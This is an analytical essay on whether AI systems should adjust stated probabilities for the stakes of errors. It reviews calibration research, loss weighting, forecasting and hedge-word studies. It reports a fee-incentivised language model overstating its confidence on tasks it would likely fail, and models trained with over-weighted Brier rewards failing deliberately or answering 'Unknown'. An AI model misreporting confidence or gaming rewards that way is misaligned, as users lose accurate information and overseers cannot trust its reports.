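Another group saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities to players' confidence. Players' final guesses improved by only about 2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving players better evidence of their own rather than from changing the AI's number. Alignment may matter more over time, since *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make learning the best decision policy more efficient.

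These experiments show that changing a displayed confidence can change decisions, sometimes for the better, but none of them tested adjusting it because one kind of mistake was worse than another.

### When users find out

People can learn to correct for shading quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them after each judgment whether they had been correct. The whole study took a typical participant nine minutes. In one condition, the AI was so overconfident that an answer stated at 75% was as likely to be wrong as right. People in this group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, about the same as in the condition where the AI's confidence was not inflated.

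Doctors would probably adapt more slowly than the participants, who got immediate feedback from an AI whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. A doctor who treats a patient and sees the symptoms disappear may never learn whether the patient had the infection. Some distortions are also harder to learn than others. When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. Shading that varied from one disease to another would also be harder to learn than a constant shift.

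The system that triples its probabilities illustrates each case. The table also includes a second doctor, who uses the correct 5% threshold. A doctor who knows about the tripling divides each figure by three.

| Doctor | 10% risk, shown as 30% | 4% risk, shown as 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Treats at 15%, unaware of shading | Treats, correctly | Waits, correctly |
| Treats at 15%, aware of shading | Waits, 1 unit worse off | Waits, correctly |
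| Treats at 5%, unaware of shading | Treats, correctly | Treats, 0.2 units worse off |
| Treats at 5%, aware of shading | Treats, correctly | Waits, correctly |

Shading improves decisions only for the doctor who is unaware of it and has the wrong threshold. Even this doctor is left with a false belief about the risk, and may tell the patient's family that it is 30%. The unaware doctor with the correct threshold counts the danger twice. Doctors who know about the shading make the same decisions they would make with accurate numbers.

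Users who learn to distrust shaded figures can also come to distrust accurate ones. Suppose the aware doctor who treats at 15% moves to a hospital whose system doesn't shade its figures, but still divides them by three. The doctor reads a true 30% risk as 10% and waits, which leaves the patient 5 units worse off on average and cancels the benefit of five successful uses of shading.

If users discount the numbers, the designer may be tempted to exaggerate more. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this kind of problem in 1982, with an informed sender advising a receiver who wants a somewhat different action. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarises their finding that the messages carry less information the further apart the two sides' aims are, until they carry none.

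In a simple version of the model, every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The user wants to act on the true probability, the designer wants the user to act as if it were 10 points higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the user took reports at face value, the designer would add 10 points. Once the user subtracted 10, the designer would add 20. This would continue, so the user could never trust a precise report.

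Users can still believe two vague messages, "low" for probabilities below 30% and "high" for the rest. They read these as 15% and 65%, the middle of each range. When the true probability is exactly 30%, the designer wants users to act on 40%, which is halfway between the two readings, so the designer has no preference between the messages. Below 30% the designer prefers "low", and above it "high", so users can believe both. If the designer wanted to shift users by 25 points or more, instead of 10, users couldn't believe any message.

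This can happen even if the designer cares only about the patient. It is enough that the designer thinks the doctor's threshold is too high, the doctor thinks it isn't, and both know they disagree.

A designer can avoid this spiral by committing to a published rule. If the rule gives each probability its own number, users can work out the probability from the number. If it groups different probabilities together, they can't, and the grouping may change what they do. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) builds on the theory of such rules, called Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow developed in a 2011 paper. Suppose half of a ward's patients have a 4% risk of infection and half have a 20% risk, and the doctor treats patients whose risk is at least 10%. If the system reports each patient's risk, the doctor treats only the second half. If it labels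 every patient "at risk", the doctor correctly infers an average risk of 12% and treats everyone. This helps the 4% patients if the right threshold for treating them is 3%, and harms them if the doctor's 10% was right. Grouping patients creates no false beliefs, but it benefits them only if the designer understands the stakes better than the doctor does.

Arghal and colleagues also tested a language model in the role of an agent that earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, so its interests differed from the user's. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that its reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating tasks, and that 71% of that loss would remain however sophisticated the user was. The model's incentive was revenue, so shading for the user's benefit need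 not be as harmful. But the same loss of information can occur whenever a system exaggerates some reports and not others without a rule that users can reverse.

### Rain forecasts and false alarms

Some weather forecasters have overstated the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of The Weather Channel's forecasts for 42 places in the United States with what happened. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

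The case shows what overstated probabilities look like, but it is weak evidence that forecasters exaggerated for the public's benefit. They may have had a reason to, since getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, but Bickel and Kim trace part of the error to the company's procedures. Its forecasters adjusted the probability indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", after which a computer program changed the numbers.

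An overstated forecast, like a blended score, leads to worse decisions only for people whose thresholds lie between the true chance and the stated one. Bickel and Kim conclude that people can take forecasts of 40% to 90% at face value but need to adjust those of 30% or less. People who haven't seen the records can't make that adjustment.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy called a forecast consistent if it matched the forecaster's own judgment, and he treated consistency as a separate virtue from accuracy and usefulness. In a 1993 passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy describes omitting uncertainty as "an extreme form of inconsistency" that generally does the most damage to a forecast's quality and value. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% but publishes 20% is also inconsistent by this standard, though less severely, because the published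 number still conveys some doubt.

Exaggerated warnings may also weaken later ones. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. They varied how often the advice gave a false alarm. The experiment, with 354 participants, found a significant but moderate "cry wolf" effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. People were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability. Outside the laboratory, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting precautions over time, and that agencies can help maintain trust by being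 open.

Even when the probabilities are accurate, nine in ten patients treated at a 10% risk of infection will turn out to be uninfected. These false alarms shouldn't surprise a doctor who was told "10%", but they give one who was told "60%" good reason to ignore the system's next warning.

A defender of shading could reply that the measured effect was only moderate, and that preventing a rare disaster is worth some loss of trust. This is reasonable if the exaggeration works when it is needed, but strong language doesn't guarantee action. LeClerc notes that as Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned people of "certain death", and 40% of residents still did not comply with mandatory evacuation orders.

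### The honesty objection

The moral objection to shading is that it deceives the user, even if it leads to a better outcome. When a doctor asks how likely an infection is, the designer tries to change what the doctor does by supplying a number that the designer doesn't believe. Shading also prevents the doctor from correcting the designer's mistakes about the stakes, because the doctor doesn't know that the stakes affected the number. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that the AI in their experiments "can mislead the user".

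One reply is that shading deceives no one if it is disclosed. A family that keeps its kitchen clock ten minutes fast isn't lying to anyone who knows about it. A hospital could agree with its doctors that the program will triple the probability it states for deadly infections, and print a reminder beside the number. Doctors who understood the arrangement would have no false beliefs about the risk, and could object if they thought the adjustment was wrong.

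Disclosing the shading answers the charge of deception but weakens the practical case for it. In the table above, the doctor who knows about the shading reverses it and makes the original mistake. Disclosed shading changes decisions in only two cases. Doctors may accept the adjustment as advice, but then the hospital might as well label it as advice. Or they may forget the rule when they are busy, as people forget that their clock is set fast, but then they are misled at the moment they decide, even though they once agreed to the shading.

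The objection is weaker when the altered number is used for practice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects secretly misreporting confidence, even though people learned more from the miscalibrated display. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any altered version with its purpose. Medical students could then practise on old cases with a deliberately cautious display, while doctors treating patients would see the calibrated probability.

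## Training a model on the costs of its errors

Stakes can affect a model's stated confidence even when nobody intends it. Developers often train a model to avoid its most harmful mistakes, and a common way of doing this turns every probability the model outputs into a score that mixes likelihood with stakes. A doctor who sees "68%" on the screen can't tell that this has happened, and the developers may not have noticed either.

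### How a weighted loss changes the output

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions were on past cases. The usual loss for probabilities is the log loss. If the model gives a patient a probability q of infection, the loss is −log q if the patient turns out to be infected and −log(1 − q) if not. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimises it gives the true probability, as far as its data and design allow.

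Now suppose the developers worry about missed infections and multiply the loss for infected patients by w. Among patients whose true probability is p, the average loss becomes

−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when wp / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

which is exactly the blended score. Counting patients shows why a weight of 19 turns 10% into 0.68. Of 100 such patients, the ten infected ones count as 190, the other ninety count as 90, and 190 out of 280 is 68%.

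As with any blended score, anyone who knows w can recover the probability. The weight multiplies the odds by w, so dividing by w gives back the original odds. The recovery is exact only if the model has reached the minimum loss for every type of patient, which real models only approximate.

### Rebalancing rare outcomes

Including each infected patient's record 19 times in the training data has the same effect as multiplying the loss on that record by 19. Developers often do something similar when an outcome is rare, for reasons unrelated to harm. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate, so developers balance the numbers of sick and healthy patients before training.

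The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a team that gave people who had died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125, so that both groups had equal importance. By the formula above, a person with a 1 in 125 risk would get a score of 50%. The team based the weights on how rare suicide was in the data, but a designer who judged a missed suicide to be 124 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the same weights.

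*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage that balancing the training data does to risk estimates. The researchers used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of which were malignant, to train logistic regression models to estimate the chance of malignancy. They trained some models on the original records and others on records they had balanced by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating artificial malignant ones.

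Rebalancing did not help the models tell the tumours apart, since the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. But it made the log odds too high by 1.32 to 1.50, so the models overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold. The formula predicts an error of 1.44, the natural logarithm of 4.2, because the training records held 4.2 benign cases for each malignant one. A woman with a 10% risk would appear to have one of about 32%. For doctors who refer patients at a risk of 30% or more, following the rebalanced models was worse than referring nobody.

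The distortion grows as the outcome gets rarer. In simulations where 1% of patients had the condition, rebalancing typically raised the log odds by 4.5 or more, enough to make a 1% risk look like nearly 50%. Recalibrating on the original data by shifting all the log odds by the same amount removed almost all of the error. The study covers logistic regression and resampled data, not neural networks or weighted losses, but its authors expect the same problem wherever models are not recalibrated.

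With a cut-off of 50%, rebalancing raised the share of cancers the models caught from about 30% to around 70%. But the ordinary models did about as well once the researchers lowered their cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant cases in the training records.

### Applying the costs afterwards

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, had already recommended training on the data as given and using the costs to set the threshold. Elkan argues that rebalancing the data has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. The paper also explains how to rebalance correctly. To make a program's built-in 50% cut-off act like a 5% one, for example, the developers should keep one in every 19 uninfected records.

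Elkan's example of credit card fraud shows a further advantage of estimating probabilities, which is that the same estimate can be used with different cut-offs. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Training a model with a fixed weight on fraud cannot produce both cut-offs.

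The approach depends on good probabilities, which some methods don't produce. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature as independent evidence, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan suggests finding their best threshold by experiment. Decision trees can fail more badly, because the standard procedure for simplifying them often leaves a tree that labels every patient "healthy" when the disease is rare. Changing the threshold can't fix this, so Elkan suggests simplifying the tree less.

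### When a model cannot be accurate everywhere

Every real model makes errors. The best technical argument for training on the stakes is that a model too simple to be accurate for all patients should be accurate where mistakes do the most harm.

Suppose a hospital has three groups of 100 burn patients, at low, medium and high risk of infection, and two models, L and H, that can each display only two different numbers. Model L gives the low-risk and medium-risk groups the same number, and model H gives the medium-risk and high-risk groups the same number. As before, a missed infection does 19 units of harm and a needless treatment does 1, so the threshold for treatment is a 5% risk.

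| Group | Infected | Model L shows | Model H shows | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 | 4% | 1% | Wait |
| Medium risk | 7 | 4% | 29% | Treat |
| High risk | 51 | 51% | 29% | Treat |

Both models are calibrated, but L is far more accurate. Its average squared distance from the true risks is 0.0006, compared with 0.032 for H. Yet doctors who follow L leave the medium-risk group untreated, which leads to a total loss of 201 units. Those who follow H make the best choice for everyone, and the total loss is 161 units.

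Ordinary training would choose L. Training with missed infections weighted by 19 would too, because the weighted log loss is 433 for L and 494 for H. Weighting the loss protects decisions only crudely, since it still rewards the model for separating a 7% risk from a 51% risk when doctors treat at both. Decision-focused learning would choose H, because it trains the predictor on the losses from the decisions that its predictions lead to.

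Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani make a similar argument about Bayesian statistics in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011). In theory, a statistician can work out the probabilities first and bring in the losses later, but the exact probabilities are often too hard to compute, so the statistician approximates them. In loss-calibrated inference, the statistician chooses the approximation that leads to the best decision.

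In one example, the operator of a nuclear plant must either shut it down, at a moderate cost, or keep it running and risk a meltdown. The evidence suggests the temperature is probably safe, but a second, smaller cluster of possibilities lies around the critical point. The operator can represent these possibilities only with a single bell curve. One standard method fits the curve to the larger cluster and ignores the smaller one. Another matches the overall average and spread, but understates the chance of overheating by enough that the operator wrongly keeps the plant running. A loss-calibrated curve, fitted to take the costs of errors into account, describes the temperature less faithfully but leads the operator to shut the plant down.

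The gains in their experiments were small. They scored methods from 0, for the best possible decisions, to 1, for always making the opposite choice. In one test with a threshold of about 16%, loss calibration improved a simple approximation's score from 0.0099 to 0.0084, while a better approximation that ignored the losses scored 0.0011. At a threshold of 5%, loss calibration made almost no difference (0.1891 to 0.1890), and the better approximation scored 0.0033. When a better model is available, using it may help more than fitting a poor one to the stakes.

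A model fitted to one user's stakes can also harm other users. For drug-sensitive patients, a needless course is a loss of 6 units and the treatment threshold is 24%. L leads to the right choice in all three groups. H shows 29% for the medium-risk group, so doctors would treat all 100 patients, 93 of whom are uninfected. Treating them would lose 558 units, while waiting would lose 133.

### One predictor for many users

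Computer scientists have looked for predictors that serve many users whose stakes aren't known in advance. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) consider a company that sells a skin-disease model to several hospitals with different treatments and priorities. Full calibration would protect all of them, but checking it takes too much data. With seven possible diagnoses and probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 8,008 different forecasts, and checking each one would require its own group of patients.

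Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, called decision calibration. Any user choosing among a limited number of actions, whatever their losses, must be able to correctly calculate from the predictions alone how much a decision rule will lose on average. Users then do best by acting on their own losses, and gain nothing by using a rule designed for someone else's. The data needed grows only moderately with the number of actions and diagnoses.

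The algorithm searches for the way of grouping the forecasts that makes the predictions most wrong on average, corrects the probabilities in each group, and repeats. On images of skin lesions, a hospital using the original predictions would generally have lost much more than it expected. After the correction, expected and actual losses almost matched, although the decisions improved only slightly. The guarantee applies to averages, not to individual patients. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even though it needs little data.

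Zhao and colleagues also show that if a system reports only how sure it is of its top answer, a calibrated figure supports one type of decision, whether to give the answer or say "I don't know". A doctor who reads "harmless mole, 70%" can't tell whether the other 30% is melanoma or another harmless condition, so can't decide whether to remove the mole.

Decision calibration does not help with models L and H, since both are already calibrated. Omniprediction is more demanding. *Omnipredictors* (2021) requires that, for every loss function in some broad class, a user can convert the predictor's output into actions that do almost as well as the best of a set of simpler rules for that loss. If the set contained L and H, an omnipredictor would have to nearly match H for typical patients and L for drug-sensitive ones.

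A model can do both if it shows 1%, 7% and 51%, but not if it shows only two numbers. An omnipredictor may therefore have to be more complex than any of the rules it competes with. Omniprediction answers the argument from limited capacity only if developers can afford a larger model and the data to train it. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes efficient methods for a wide class of losses that change smoothly. Losses that jump at a threshold, as in a choice between treating and waiting, are harder to handle, and *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) explains that a fixed list of thresholds cannot simply replace the full range of possible thresholds.

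### Rewarding language models for accurate confidence

Language models usually learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which they try many answers and become more likely to give those that earn a high reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This does not penalise guessing, and a model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

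reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects the most by stating p, and its expected reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Nothing in the formula depends on what a mistake would cost the user.

A model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, had an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the standard reward. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the standard reward. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the standard reward and 0.40 before either kind of training. A gap of 21 percentage points is still large for a doctor using a 5% threshold.

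Training has to include a reward for being correct. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

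Even with a reward for correctness, too heavy a penalty for miscalibration can have a similar effect. If the Brier term counts double, a model that is less than 50% sure gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing. On one set of questions, training with this reward cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Some models trained with rewards that can favour deliberate failure ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

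Developers can also reintroduce the stakes through the reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, tests a reward with separate calibration weights for right and wrong answers. If the reward uses squared errors and weights wrong answers three times as heavily as right ones, a model that is 70% sure does best by stating 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or 44%. The stated figure again combines uncertainty with stakes, this time lowered for caution.

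*SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check claims against sources. Part of its reward adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong. The paper justifies the difference by the serious harm that overconfident errors can do in safety-critical use, but these values encourage overconfidence. A model maximises its expected reward from this term by stating 100% confidence whenever it is more than 40% sure of its verdict, and 0% otherwise. The paper attributes a small, systematic bias towards negative verdicts to this term.

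In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) included users' stakes in the reward without distorting the model's stated confidence. They averaged the payoffs from answering or declining over users with every possible confidence threshold, much as Schervish did for forecasts. When the thresholds are spread evenly, this gives the same reward that Damani and colleagues used.

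They had first tried stating a threshold in each training prompt and rewarding the model for answering or declining accordingly. In these preliminary tests, the model's refusals barely changed with the threshold, and it declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Training the model to state its confidence, and applying the threshold afterwards, worked much better. On difficult maths problems, this method's calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after standard training, and accuracy was slightly higher. On obscure factual questions, which the model had not trained on and got right only 6% of the time, the error was still 0.46.

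A developer who fears overconfidence can choose a proper reward that penalizes it more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that is 70% sure gets the highest expected reward by stating 70%. Overstating by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and understating by 20 points lowers it by 0.05. In their experiments, models trained with rewards of this type were generally less overconfident than models trained with rewards that penalized overstatement less. Choosing a reward this way lets the stakes influence which way an imperfect model tends to err, but the model still does best by reporting its probability of being right.

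## Hedges, warnings and what developers ask of AI assistants

A model that has learned to report accurate probabilities often has to put them into words, and people interpret those words differently depending on what they describe. If a doctor says that a patient will "possibly" go deaf, the patient is likely to infer a higher probability than if the doctor says "possibly" about insomnia. Psychologists call this the severity effect. The stakes can therefore change how people interpret a hedge, even when the speaker means to convey only probability.

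### Severity and base rates

Weber and Hilton (1990) concluded in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* that people's readings of probability phrases depend on both how common an event seems and how severe it is. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes one of the experiments, in which participants imagined a doctor using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. At first they gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, which people generally assume to be rarer. After the researchers told them that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

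Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gives a simpler summary. Among people who thought they were as likely to get skin cancer as gastric trouble, a "slight chance" of skin cancer meant a higher probability than a "slight chance" of gastric trouble. The two accounts are compatible if the phrase meant a higher probability for cancer than for mild conditions, but a lower one than for moderately severe conditions. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner also found a severity effect in descriptions of environmental hazards.

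The main rival explanation is the base rate, or how often the event happens in general. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986), professional weather forecasters judged medical statements and students judged forecasts of everyday events. Both groups read higher probabilities into words such as "possible" when the event was more common. Weber reports that people's readings were a weighted average of the word's own meaning and the base rate. If "likely" on its own means 80% and has three-quarters of the weight, "rain is likely" means about 73% in a city where it rains on half of all days, and 61% in one where it rains on 4% of them. A forecaster who says "likely" has usually already allowed for the local climate, so the listener counts it twice.

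Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so base rates tend to hide a severity effect. They can also make the effect appear reversed, which may have happened in an experiment by Patt and Schrag. They gave each of 152 science students one of four questions about the weather in Boston in early September. Some students played a television forecaster and chose a phrase for a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane or a few snow flurries. They tended to choose stronger phrases for the hurricane. Others played viewers and heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The most common reading was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

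Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the chance of severe events and that listeners expect this and correct for it. But the viewers may have thought that hurricanes hardly ever reach Boston, since the question said that such storms usually go elsewhere. Base rates are less able to explain the student forecasters' choices. In an earlier experiment that Patt and Schrag describe, people told that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching malaria chose weaker phrases for this chance if the destination was Honolulu than if it was Calcutta, so a low base rate seems to weaken the words people choose. If the student forecasters thought hurricanes were rarer than snow, they should have described the hurricane in weaker terms, but they did the opposite.

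The malaria experiment also shows that stating a probability as a number does not fully remove the effect of context. When the researchers later asked people to recall the figure, those in the Calcutta group remembered a higher one.

### Why readers raise the number

Weber attributes the severity effect to readers allowing for the consequences of misreading a vague phrase. Someone who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while overestimating it leads to a few unnecessary check-ups. Readers who have to settle on one number for such a phrase will therefore err upwards. The theory predicts no effect when both errors are equally harmful, and the reverse effect when overestimating does more harm.

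Weber cites a study of used-car prices in which people showed the same habit. Participants saw several estimates of a car's value and judged its true value on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. Those acting for buyers gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for sellers gave more to the high ones. In Weber's illustration, a trusted mechanic values a car at $2,300 and a less expert uncle values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's estimate 70% of the weight yields $2,150. Someone afraid of overpaying then moves 25 percentage points of weight to the lower estimate and arrives at $2,025. Someone afraid of selling too cheaply moves the same amount to the higher estimate and arrives at $2,275, though both would say they were estimating what the car is worth.

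If Weber is right, many people blend probability and value into a single score when they hear a vague hedge. Weber takes this as evidence against the "divide and conquer" approach of decision analysts, and it is a good reason to doubt that people separate the two unaided. It also weakens the case for an AI system adjusting its stated confidence for danger, because readers may already make that adjustment themselves.

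### "Possibly" as tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, offer another explanation. A hedge can soften bad news as well as express doubt. Someone who says "Your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you" is being tactful rather than uncertain, and a listener who recognises this will conclude that the claim is probably true. Listeners more readily interpret a hedge as tact when the news is worse.

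Researchers asked people in France to imagine that their family doctor had said they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and had said the same about deafness. About 4% of the French population developed each condition in 2000. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. They also said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or being tactful. The researchers excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news and 16 who didn't answer that question, which left 810.

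| How people understood "possibly" | Insomnia: best-fitting probability | Deafness: best-fitting probability |
|---|---|---|
| As uncertainty | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| As tact | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

The averages in the uncertainty and tact rows hardly differ between deafness and insomnia. Most of the severity effect arises because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness (60%) than about insomnia (17.4%). If only 17.4% had thought so for deafness, its average would have been about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the averages were 57% and 56%.

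This fits the theory well, but participants decided for themselves whether the doctor was being tactful, after giving their ratings. Someone who already thought deafness was probable, perhaps out of worry, could then have explained the doctor's "possibly" as tact. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to tell randomly chosen participants what the doctor intended. They also tested only one word, though they expect similar results for others.

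Speakers use hedges to be polite. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study of American speech in which 39% of probability terms were used this way. It is less clear that people distort probabilities when they give bad news. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, point out that earlier researchers had assumed this to explain how listeners behave. A patient may therefore mistake a doctor's uncertainty for tact and overestimate the risk.

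Hedges also imply recommendations. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. For the burned patient with a 10% risk, "there's a chance it's infected" and "it's unlikely to be infected" are both true, but the first sounds like a reason to treat and the second like a reason to wait. An assistant that expresses probabilities only in words is therefore likely to give advice, whether or not its developers intended it to.

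### How language models choose the words

Language models could have picked up the human habit of using stronger words for more dangerous events. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models for this habit. Each model was given 100 numbers representing another program's estimates of a probability, and was asked to describe that probability with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The probability was that of a flood, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a winning bet, a good restaurant or a sighting of the aurora. The same numbers appeared in every setting, so a model whose choice of phrase depended on the stakes would describe them differently from one setting to another.

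The researchers found no systematic effect of the stakes. The setting did affect how well many of the models matched phrases to probabilities, but not in a consistent direction. It had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, which used a single phrase for each level of probability. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for ordering its phrases correctly, but when its phrases were converted to probabilities using published scales, they were off by an average of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models did much worse, and all nine tended to overstate the probability.

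The models also had to choose a phrase for how certain the estimate itself was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". None did this well. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and every model kept to a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. A different way of measuring uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Some of this vagueness may be sensible caution, since the scoring penalised models for avoiding the extreme phrases.

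The test covers only translating given numbers into words from a fixed list. In ordinary conversation, a model has to judge its own answer and can also leave out the probability. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were less likely to explain a probability if the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. In such cases, the stakes would leave the user with less information about the risk rather than distorted information.

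Even if a model uses its words the same way in every setting, people may not understand them the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by treating a hedge as a range of probabilities that different readers might perceive. The method estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects this against how often such answers are right, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer. It improved calibration by up to 58%. However, the list of hedges came from language models' ratings of statements, and it gives each hedge one range whatever the topic. People in France took "possible" to mean a 59% chance when the condition was insomnia and a 67% chance when it was deafness, so a system that used the word for a 59% chance of either would make deafness sound more likely to them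 than it intended.

### Three responses to a dangerous question

An assistant can respond to the danger in a high-stakes question in different ways. Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of a drug for a child who weighs 12 kg. The assistant recalls a rate of 15 mg per kg and calculates a dose of 180 mg. Given its evidence, there is a 90% chance that this is right and a 10% chance that the rate is 5 mg per kg, in which case the correct dose is 60 mg and 180 mg would be a serious overdose. The drug and numbers are invented.

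| Response | What the nurse reads | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be less sure | "180 mg. I'm about 60% sure." | 60%, although the evidence supports 90% |
| Warn about the consequences | "180 mg. I'm about 90% sure. Check the label before giving it, because if I'm wrong this could be three times too much." | 90% |
| Check before answering | "180 mg. I've looked at the label, and I'm more than 99% sure." | Over 99%, because there is new evidence |

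Only the first response changes stated confidence because of the stakes. The warning keeps it at 90% and gives the nurse a reason to guard against the 10% chance of error. If a wrong dose does 100 units of harm and reading the label takes the nurse 1 unit of effort, checking prevents 10 units of harm on average. A mistake about the year a film came out might do 0.5 units of harm, so checking would prevent only 0.05 units on average and would not be worth the effort. The assistant should state 90% confidence in both cases but warn only the nurse.

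The stakes determine how hard the assistant should look for evidence, such as by checking the label, but only what it finds should change its confidence. Suppose the lookup confirms a correct dose 98% of the time and wrongly confirms an incorrect one 2% of the time. If it confirms the 180 mg, the probability that the dose is right rises from 90% to 99.8%. If it gives 60 mg instead, the probability that 180 mg is right falls to about 16%, and the assistant should change its answer.

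Claiming to be less sure can still help. A nurse who would skip the label at 90% but read it at 60% avoids an average of 9 units of loss if the assistant says 60%, and some people who ignore an explicit warning may respond to a lower number. But understating confidence can also do harm, because the nurse may have information of her own. Suppose she has no label to hand and remembers the dose as 60 mg. Her memory is right 70% of the time in such cases and is independent of the assistant's evidence, and she had no other reason to prefer either dose before hearing from the assistant. If she combines her memory with the assistant's honest 90% for 180 mg, the probability that 180 mg is right is 79%. If the assistant falsely says 60%, she calculates 39%, so she gives 60 mg and is wrong 79% of the time instead of 21%.

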